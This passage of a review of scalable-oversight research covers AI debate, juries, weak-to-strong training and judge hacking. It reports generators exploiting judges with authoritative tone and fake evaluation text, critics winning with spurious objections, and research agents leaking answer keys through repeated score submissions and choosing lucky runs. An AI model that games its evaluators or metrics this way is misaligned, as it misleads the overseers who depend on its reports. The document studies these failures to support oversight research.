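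Across both groups, participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer when they talked to it. Participants would have fewer such opportunities with a model that had consistent false beliefs or lied skilfully.

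Study 2 gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Ten people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

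Online research made participants more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants who verified a few of them may have trusted its conclusion too. Paying some participants an extra $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

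The questions may be part of the explanation. If the web pages a beginner finds tend to support the wrong answer, someone who had never seen the model's answer would also become more confident in the wrong one. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing people who had and had not seen the model's answer, on only the questions the model got wrong. Ten unaided people are too few for a precise comparison.

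### Longer speeches, jargon and fallacies

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could win a debate when the evidence stayed the same. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story, in which one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to use professional-sounding jargon, to contain logical fallacies, or to exploit anchoring, which is people's tendency to give too much weight to the first information they receive. They rewrote each side equally often.

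These changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would normally win half of its debates would win about 58.6% if it used such a manipulation and 41.4% if its opponent did. The estimates for the four types ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was significant alone, so the study can't show which ones work.

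Liu and colleagues also screened each manipulated debate with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and they rewrote the others until they passed. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations chosen because they worked on AI judges, and an ordinary long-winded argument might sway people less. The screening is reasonable for a study of what a determined debater could do, but the researchers did not test whether models would learn these tricks by themselves.

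Only 30% of participants correctly identified the biased side. Of these, 48% had voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Recognising manipulation may help people resist it, but participants answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the difference could equally come from the stories. These figures also imply that judges were right only about half the time overall. The researchers had made the task hard by choosing the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. The study shows that style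 affects verdicts, but because no group judged the cases without a debate, it can't show whether debate helps or harms accuracy.

### How all of these results can be true

A single group of judges could produce all of these patterns. Suppose they answer 60 of 100 questions correctly on their own, 70 after a debate, and 60 after hearing a consultant who is wrong half the time. Suppose also that a model choosing its own answers gets 75 right. Debate then leads to more correct answers than unaided judgement or consultancy, but fewer than simply accepting the model's answers. If a stylistic trick adds 8.6 percentage points for whoever uses it, the judges get about 61 right after a debate when only dishonest debaters use it, and about 79 when only honest debaters do.

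Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues tested whether people judge better after hearing both sides, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can improve on a model that is usually right, and Liu and colleagues tested how much presentation can change a verdict. None of the manipulated debates had tricks on both sides. If such tricks help honest and dishonest debaters equally, the effects may largely cancel out. No one has yet measured whether they help dishonest debaters more, which would be a serious problem for debate.

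### What each answer key leaves out

Scientific consensus provides a trustworthy answer key for the COVID-19 claims because researchers had already investigated them. Rahman and colleagues also avoided claims whose truth was likely to change over time. This selection excludes claims that experts still dispute, which are closer to the questions that would need scalable oversight. The debaters could also cite published work that settled the claims, but no such work exists for a superhuman question.

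Carro and colleagues wrote their own answer key from reliable sources, and no experts in the relevant fields checked it. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing technologies have enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs. A reader who takes this to mean a whole organ fit for transplant could reasonably disagree, and the study would count that reader as mistaken. If such a reader later agrees with the statement, the study would count this as a correction, though the reader may only have changed how they understand the wording.

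Recchia and colleagues used law, medicine and Lojban questions that experts checked. Like exam questions, these came with the facts needed to answer them, but a lawyer with a real client has to find out which facts matter. A supervisor who is good at choosing between two options could still fail to notice that an important fact was missing.

The writer of a detective story decides who is guilty and includes a clue in the text, but a safety assessment may contain no such clue. In one of the stories, a quarterback's mother says he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the detectives have already seen it in his locker. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, perhaps because solving these stories depends on such clues.

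### Replacing the judge with a jury

One response to biased judges is to use several, and *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (Voudouris, 2026), a talk by a cognitive scientist at AISI, proposed having juries of people decide debates. The idea relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each juror is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach 64.8% as a group of three and 71.0% as a group of seven. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the same groups are right 35.2% and 29.0% of the time, so adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

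When jurors share the same errors, a majority vote may add little accuracy, even if each juror is right more often than not. Suppose every juror has a 90% chance of being right on 60 questions out of 100, but a common misconception reduces that chance to 15% on the other 40. A jury of three would score 97.2% on the first set and 6.1% on the second, or 60.8% overall, compared with 60% for a single juror. If a debater could steer every argument toward the misconception, one juror would be right 15% of the time and the jury 6% of the time. Voudouris warns of debaters exploiting a systematic error that the vote then amplifies.

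Carro and colleagues tested juries by grouping people who had separately judged the same debate into 72 sets of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of juries before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more confident jurors more weight raised the final figure to 65.3%. Most of the improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the experiments that supplied the jurors were right about 59% of the time after a debate, so majority voting added only about four points. Juries in which most members had started with the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for juries in which most had started with the false one.

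When groups of people talked for a few minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 63%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to reach agreement, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven drawn from different AI models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers had also given the panel members different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

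The debaters in these experiments argued for fixed statements, so they could not search for a misconception that the whole jury shared. Ideally, the members of a real jury would rarely make the same mistakes. Checking this requires questions with known answers, but jurors who make different mistakes on those questions might still make the same one on a question that nobody can check.

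## Does debate still help once models are trained to win over the judge?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or model followed an instruction to argue for an answer, and a judge read the result. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They called alignment "a training-time problem", because a system's incentives are hard to repair afterwards. They also hoped that debate training would be stable. If training were unstable, models might learn to be honest, forget how to answer a liar, and then start losing to liars.

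A judge who decides accurately between untrained debaters may be misled by debaters that have had thousands of games to find the judge's weaknesses. The measure of success also changes with training, because developers keep only the opening answers, so training has worked if those answers are correct more often.

### Measuring what a protocol rewards

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that comparing a judge's accuracy after debate and after consultancy is the wrong way to evaluate a training method. Their example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge always believes the answer that the model picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so OpenTrust would score well on accuracy while giving a model no reason to be truthful.

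Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Researchers run the protocol twice on each question, with the model defending the right answer in the first run and the wrong one in the second. If the judge gives the defended answer a probability of *p*₁ in the first run and *p*₀ in the second, the score is log *p*₁ − log *p*₀. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the score is zero.

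When two identical debaters speak at the same time, both runs produce the same debate, and the score depends only on how strongly the judge believes the right answer. Judge accuracy is then a reasonable measure for debate, but not for consultancy, where the two runs are separate conversations.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models as the speakers, some of which had a calculator. To keep the score from becoming infinite, they reported results using twice the difference between the two probabilities, which is at most 2.

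| Protocol | Score | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge asks questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |

Debate leads consultancy by about one point but leads the judge alone by less than 0.2, so consultancy is a weak baseline on this measure too.

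The measure still needs an answer key, because someone has to know which run contains the lie. The models are also instructed to lie. The score describes the incentive before any training, so only a training experiment can show whether that incentive persists.

### The first gain from training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. They rewarded each speech according to how confident a version of GPT-4-Turbo ended up being in the speaker's answer. Training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, whereas an earlier attempt at Anthropic had found no significant gain. Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but left the judge no more accurate.

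The trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as they did before training, while the consultants mostly repeated themselves. Refutation seems to have mattered little, since the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The researchers assigned each debater its answer, so training could improve only the arguments.

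### Training with no opponent

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows what can happen when nobody argues against the model. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems and judged its own solutions, and training favoured the ones it accepted. Zhou withheld an answer key from both the model and the training process. Without that key, training would have looked successful, because the share of solutions the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. The share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

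Accuracy was low because Zhou deliberately prevented the model from reasoning before it answered. The acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers, because those are the only answers the judge can accept by mistake. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the difference after training was only nine points. Judge hacking can therefore grow most on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

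Adding judges helped only a little. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted a solution only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of the wrong ones after training. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first worked much better. That judge accepted only 1% of wrong solutions, compared with 72% for a judge that recalculated the answer while looking at the model's solution. This works only if the judge can solve the problem, which it cannot do on a superhuman question. Debate instead relies on an opponent to find the error.

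### Google DeepMind's experiment

The most detailed test of this idea so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. They kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, unchanged. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test questions itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

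In each debate, one copy of the model, the generator, writes a solution, and another copy, the critic, replies. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Unlike the debaters in most earlier studies, the generator chooses its own answer. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results of this training. For comparison, they trained one model with the judge but no critic, and another with rewards based on the correct answers.

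| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Before rounding, training on correct answers beat training with the judge alone by 4.67 percentage points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.11. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap (2.11/4.67). This percentage is imprecise because the gap is small and the result for training on correct answers comes from a single run. The share would be 66% if that result were at the lower end of its 95% interval, or 23% if instead debate's average were at the lower end of its own interval.

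The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower and trained the generator on only half of each batch, so the generator may have had less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge. Its higher peak suggests that the critic did more than slow it down, but a run without a critic at the same learning rate would be a fairer comparison.

### How judge hacking shows up

The researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. Then

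MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The invented example below has 100 solutions, of which 70 are always right.

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Generator's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hacking | 60 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
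| Generator exploits the judge | 68 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 10 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

In the second row, the reward has risen a great deal, but the solutions are no better. MCC falls when the judge becomes either too trusting or too suspicious, so it can reveal hacking by either player.

When DeepMind trained the generator with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while MCC fell, and accuracy peaked, then declined. The generator came to rely on an authoritative tone and on text made to look like part of the evaluation, which eventually appeared in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

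The ability to please the judge also carried over to new questions better than mathematical skill did. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it earned much more reward on questions it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was smaller when the judge supplied the reward. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model that learns to exploit a judge on questions with known answers may easily do the same on questions without them.

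### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate gives a second player a reason to hack the judge. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every game. According to the team's blog post, accuracy collapsed. The researchers then penalised critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results. The researchers think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

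The critics remained dishonest despite the limits. A critic told to confirm correct solutions attacked them as often as one told to find the strongest evidence against them. The post compares the critic to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth. The critic is allowed to lie because developers will keep only the generator's first answer. But if a subtle error takes 300 words to explain, a critic limited to 150 may be unable to show the judge why it matters.

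The judge's understanding was also a limitation. In a separate test, the researchers used correct answers to train a critic to persuade the judge of the right verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. The same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was its task, so much of the difficulty lay in convincing the judge.

A reply from the generator helped when the judge was weakened but made no difference with the normal judge. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited that verdict to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge's agreement with the truth held up best with a critique and a reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. With both, the generator became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help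 a weak judge?*, found that debate between untrained models beats consultancy only if the judge is capable enough, so a still weaker judge might not benefit.

The researchers also told some generators to give convincing wrong answers. Training largely erased the effect of this instruction, and these generators reached about the same peak accuracy as the others, which is good evidence that the reward favoured correct solutions. But they had stopped lying by the end, so we can learn little from the test about a system that keeps a hidden goal throughout training.

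### A similar experiment with a different result

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment that used a similar game, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and easier math problems. The generator also became more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training.

The last row of the invented example shows how both can happen. The judge accepts only 14% of correct solutions, but it accepts just 3% of wrong ones. The generator gets little reward overall but more when it is right, so its accuracy can improve for a while even though the judge's verdicts have become a poor guide to the truth.

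DeepMind thinks the results differ because the Qwen3 model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training. The other team had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning, whereas DeepMind's model still had both skills to learn. DeepMind also used stronger models and updated all of their parameters. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. But DeepMind's critics also came to dominate when their responses had no length limit, so limiting how much the critic writes may matter at least as much as choosing harder problems.

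It is also unclear how much the critic needs to learn. DeepMind found that critics not trained alongside the generator gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. But its paper cites another experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising it added little more. That experiment used the best of several attempts instead of training the model, which may explain the difference.

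*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports less success with prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. They had only 1 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger models.

### What sets the pace

According to DeepMind's paper, judge hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the model being trained. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether this gap matters or only the judge's quality. DeepMind's results with a weakened judge cannot answer this, because weakening a judge both lowers its quality and widens the gap.

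Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with different judges, in 12 combinations and without critics. Wherever Wang recorded the judges' acceptance rate, it rose, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points. Training the larger model on correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's rewards were part of the reason for the small gains, at least for that model.

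In all but one combination, the judge was at least as large as the model. Wang's comparison of two pairs does not support the idea that a judge with a larger size advantage takes longer to win over. Wang measured how soon the judge accepted half of the wrong solutions that it would originally have rejected. This took about 26 steps for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and a judge six times its size, and about 90 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a judge five times its size.

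Hacking went less far when the judge started out better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Judge size was a poor predictor of the extent of hacking across developers. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept between 37% and 85% of the wrong solutions they had originally rejected, depending on the judge. Still, Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations for either the speed or the extent of hacking. Only one judge was smaller than the model, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study barely tests judges weaker than the model, the case that matters most for scalable oversight.

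If the judge's quality matters most, developers could choose a better judge before training begins. But to measure a judge's quality, they need solutions they already know are right or wrong.

### Choosing when to stop

A developer without an answer key can measure the reward but not the accuracy. When DeepMind trained with the judge alone, the reward did not show that accuracy had peaked. The 72.6% figure comes from the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, which the researchers could identify only because they had the answers. A developer who stopped training when the reward levelled off would probably have kept a less accurate checkpoint. In the most extreme of Wang's combinations, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

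The stability of debate training is therefore more valuable than its two-point lead at the peak. If accuracy levels off and stays there, a developer can stop late without losing much. Comparing peaks may even understate debate's advantage, because it assumes that training without a critic stops at the best point, which nobody could find in practice.

But the researchers used the correct answers to make debate stable. They could see that accuracy collapsed when critiques were too long, and try limiting the length. They also tried having the judge compare two solutions, but dropped this when it led to faster hacking. Some failures would be visible without the answers, since anyone can notice a critic winning nearly every game. But the generator's reward rises whether it is improving or learning to fool the judge, so the reward alone doesn't show which is happening.

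A limit of 150 words suits competition mathematics, where one sentence can sometimes identify the mistake. A critique of a safety assessment may need far more space, and developers would have no accuracy curve to show when they had allowed too much. The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for the truth on such tasks. But in Zhou's results, after a model had trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge, a 14-billion-parameter one also accepted more of its wrong answers, 77% instead of 57%. Developers could instead mix in questions with known answers and watch for a fall in MCC, but this would warn them in time only if hacking began on those questions at least as early as on the others.

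## Does weak supervision still work when no reference labels exist?

Weak-to-strong training can run on questions that nobody can answer, because a strong student can learn from a weak teacher's labels without anyone knowing which ones are right. But the developer will then have difficulty telling how well the student has learned.

When Burns and colleagues introduced the method at OpenAI in 2023, they measured success by the performance gap recovered. It compares the accuracies of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model trained on ground truth:

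PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that copies its teacher perfectly scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

### Why nobody can compute the score on a superhuman question

All three terms are accuracies, so measuring them requires true labels. The ceiling requires true labels both to train the model and to grade its answers.

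Without true labels, a company could still count how often the student and teacher disagree, but it could not tell from that count which one is right more often. The same problem arises when a critic and a judge disagree about solutions.

| Decision | In the 2023 language experiments | On a superhuman question |
|---|---|---|
| Who teaches | A small model trained on true labels | People who make an unknown number of mistakes |
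| What the student learns from | The teacher's labels | The teacher's labels |
| When to stop training | When agreement with the teacher's labels on separate examples is best | The same rule |
| Which method to use | The one with the highest PGR | No score to compare |
| How good the result could have been | A ceiling model trained on true labels | Unknown |

Burns and colleagues measured how much true labels help in deciding when to stop training. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors, sometimes before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment according to the true labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping according to the teacher's labels. They called using the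 true labels this way "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method.

### What the 2023 experiments found

The students were models from the GPT-4 family. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On the chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when the teacher was closer to the student in size. On the reward-model data, it was usually about 10%. The reward-model result matters most for oversight, because developers use reward models to train AI systems on human judgements.

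The best results came from giving weight to the student's own answers during training. The student's training target is (1 − α) × the teacher's label + α × the student's own answer, where α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If the teacher gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student classifies it as true, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

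The method also used some information from the ground truth. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets so that about half the answers were true, and the method counted exactly half of the student's answers in each batch as true. A company would not know the right proportion. The researchers report that fixing the proportion at half usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings, and they suggest estimating it from the teacher's labels when the classes are unbalanced.

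### Two ways in which the experiment may be too easy

Burns and colleagues warned that future models may imitate their human supervisors' errors more easily than the student models in their experiments imitated the errors of a weak teacher model. Training on a vast amount of human writing makes a model good at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong, but doesn't train it comparably to predict a small language model's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors in the experiments, but this is less encouraging if those errors were simply hard to predict.

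To see what happens when imitation is easy, they added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and with the self-trust method it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This is an extreme case, since the student only had to copy a word from the question, whereas a real model would have to predict its supervisor's judgment. But it produces something like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator in a setting where researchers can measure the loss in performance.

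They also made several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions, and the students' results varied widely. A student can learn to ignore random mistakes because they follow no pattern. It is more likely to learn a consistent mistake, such as mislabelling all the longest questions. So even if a company knew that its reviewers were right 60% of the time, it could not predict how well a student would learn from them.

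They also warn that the GPT-4 student models had probably been trained on science questions much like the ones in the tests, along with people's answers. The teacher's labels may only have had to elicit knowledge that people had already written down. Nobody has written down the answers to superhuman questions, and answers that a model worked out for itself might be harder to elicit.

An experiment with photographs partly addresses this. It used labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier, to train DINO models, which had previously learned from images without any labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The larger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so it recovered 42% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.42). Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that a model learned without labelled examples. However, the categories were ordinary objects that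 people recognise, so human answers were still available for the task, even though the student's earlier training had not used them.

### Nine agents search for a better method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents at Anthropic worked on the problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents cost about $18,000.

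Each agent had its own workspace, where it could propose a method, train models and analyse the results, and it could read about the others' work on a forum. The researchers removed the true labels from the workspaces, so to test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the method's PGR. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, the researchers chose this problem partly because it has a single objective measure of success. If the agents found a method that worked in many fields, developers might use it to train models to evaluate research that has no such measure.

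It is reasonable to use known answers to find a method and then apply the method where no answers are known. But this plan depends on the score measuring how well the student learns from a weak teacher, and the agents found several ways to raise the score without improving that learning.

### How the score gives the answers away

The server never sent agents the true labels, but it calculated every score from them, so the scores revealed some information about the labels. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and the teacher is right on 60% and the ceiling model on 80%. One more right answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005. An agent can learn the answer to a question by changing only that prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score goes up or down. If the server reports scores precisely enough, about a thousand submissions would reveal the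 whole answer key. Wen and colleagues found agents using this method on the five questions the agents were least sure about.

Choosing the best of many training runs by their scores against the true labels also leaks information about those labels. Runs of the same method give slightly different models because each starts from different random numbers. If a method's real PGR is 0.50 and chance moves the measured result with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.63 on average, although the method is no better. In one extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random numbers, used the highest-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The student still learned only from labels that models had produced, but the agent had chosen those models by their scores against the true labels.

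Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited submissions and acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. A limit would have helped only if it were very strict, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. Human researchers who try many methods on one benchmark also leak information this way, but more slowly.

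Other agents bypassed the teacher. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it every time. On programming problems, agents wrote tests and ran the code. They also grouped solutions by the AI model that had written them and worked out which groups were usually correct. Similarly, a classifier can sometimes pick out a benchmark's right answers from their wording alone. A high PGR shows that the final answers were right, but not how the student learned them. Testing on harder problems did not expose these shortcuts, because many worked there too.

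Anthropic reports that the researchers detected these entries and disqualified them. They had also limited the agents' main search to the chat task, which was harder to cheat on. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and they had to read what the agents had done to recognise them, because the scores looked like those of a good method.

A later study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, guarded against leakage more carefully. Its agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. They could see their scores on some benchmarks, but the researchers kept their scores on another hidden. For two further tests, the researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method on simulated conversations that they hadn't used to select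 it. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agents had rerun the same training in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caution that the best of about 150 scored methods will look better than it is.

These precautions make the result more trustworthy, but each requires another test with a reliable score. Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours because public benchmarks for them already existed, and contrast them with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure.

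### Moving the methods to new tasks

Lucky runs and leaked labels cannot explain all of the 0.97, because the method also worked on new datasets. The researchers tried it on mathematics and programming, changing its settings but not the method itself. It reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it scored twice the human result. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code. Without labels for its task, a company choosing between these methods would not have known which one would fail.

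The researchers also tried a top method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model, using Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the researchers apparently did not run this test on the method that scored 0.97.

The method has the strong model choose which of two replies it prefers, using several wordings of the question and both orders. It uses these choices to estimate how reliable each of the teacher's labels is, then trains the student on corrected labels. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect an "elicitation failure on our part", because they had the model choose A or B immediately, without reasoning first. Anthropic likewise thinks the result may reflect the limits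 of an early trial of a single idea. These explanations are plausible. The result was within the noise, so it does not prove that the method fails on large models, but the study has no evidence that any of its methods works on one.

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside a model for a pattern that separates statements from their opposites. The pattern is meant to represent truth but may not. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and similar techniques on data where something other than truth stood out. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on examples of which at least 99% were safe. None of the techniques that learned from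 those examples had an AUC above 0.75.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong methods, and a teacher's labels might correct the student's errors. But to block a shortcut, the researchers used programming data in the April study with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty. A real search for a rare, dangerous flaw would not have that balance. If a technique picked out the wrong pattern in such a search, the company might not find out until something went badly wrong.

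### When the teacher meets unfamiliar examples

In the 2023 experiments, the teacher learned from the same kind of examples that it later labelled. A person supervising a superhuman system would often judge work unlike anything they had learned from. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, imitated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs with added blur, noise, frost and other distortions. For 11 of the 19 distortions, the student did worse than its teacher.

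Natural changes, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and medical images from a different hospital, produced a similar drop. Plain weak-to-strong training had an average PGR of 1.8% across three such datasets, compared with about 61% on ordinary photographs. On one of the three, the teacher was right 26.2% of the time, the student 25.7% and the ceiling model 59.7%. The student could have learned to do far better, but the company would have been slightly better off keeping the teacher, and it could learn this only from the true labels. Results on text were better, though the student also had more examples to learn from there.

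Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several teachers. Their method first trains the student on examples where all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weight of each teacher's labels during training. With three teachers, it raised the average PGR on the three image datasets to 16.1%. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher without using any true labels, which is encouraging for a company with several human reviewers. But most of these teachers were copies of one model that differed only in their random starting points, and the researchers doubt that this captures how much human experts differ. Reweighting also cannot correct a mistake that every reviewer makes.

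## Can the truth be obtained later or replaced by other checks?

An experimenter who starts without an answer key can sometimes learn the correct answer after the judge has decided, or build a known answer into the task. Where neither is possible, the experimenter can still check whether a system's answers agree with one another.

### Waiting for the answer

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when the judge hears the arguments, so nobody can leak it. Two AI systems could debate whether a bill will become law by June, and the judge could give a probability and wait for the outcome. The experiment would not need an expert who knows more than the model.

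Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts in this way, though without a debate, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles, all about events after the forecasting models' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A lower score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

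A single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of a judgement, because a forecast of 70% may have been excellent even if the event never happened. Suppose each event in a set has a true probability of 70%, and one judge says 70% while another says 80%. The first judge's Brier score, where lower is better, is lower by only 0.01 on average, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The judges would need to answer about 340 independent questions for the expected average difference to reach twice its standard error.

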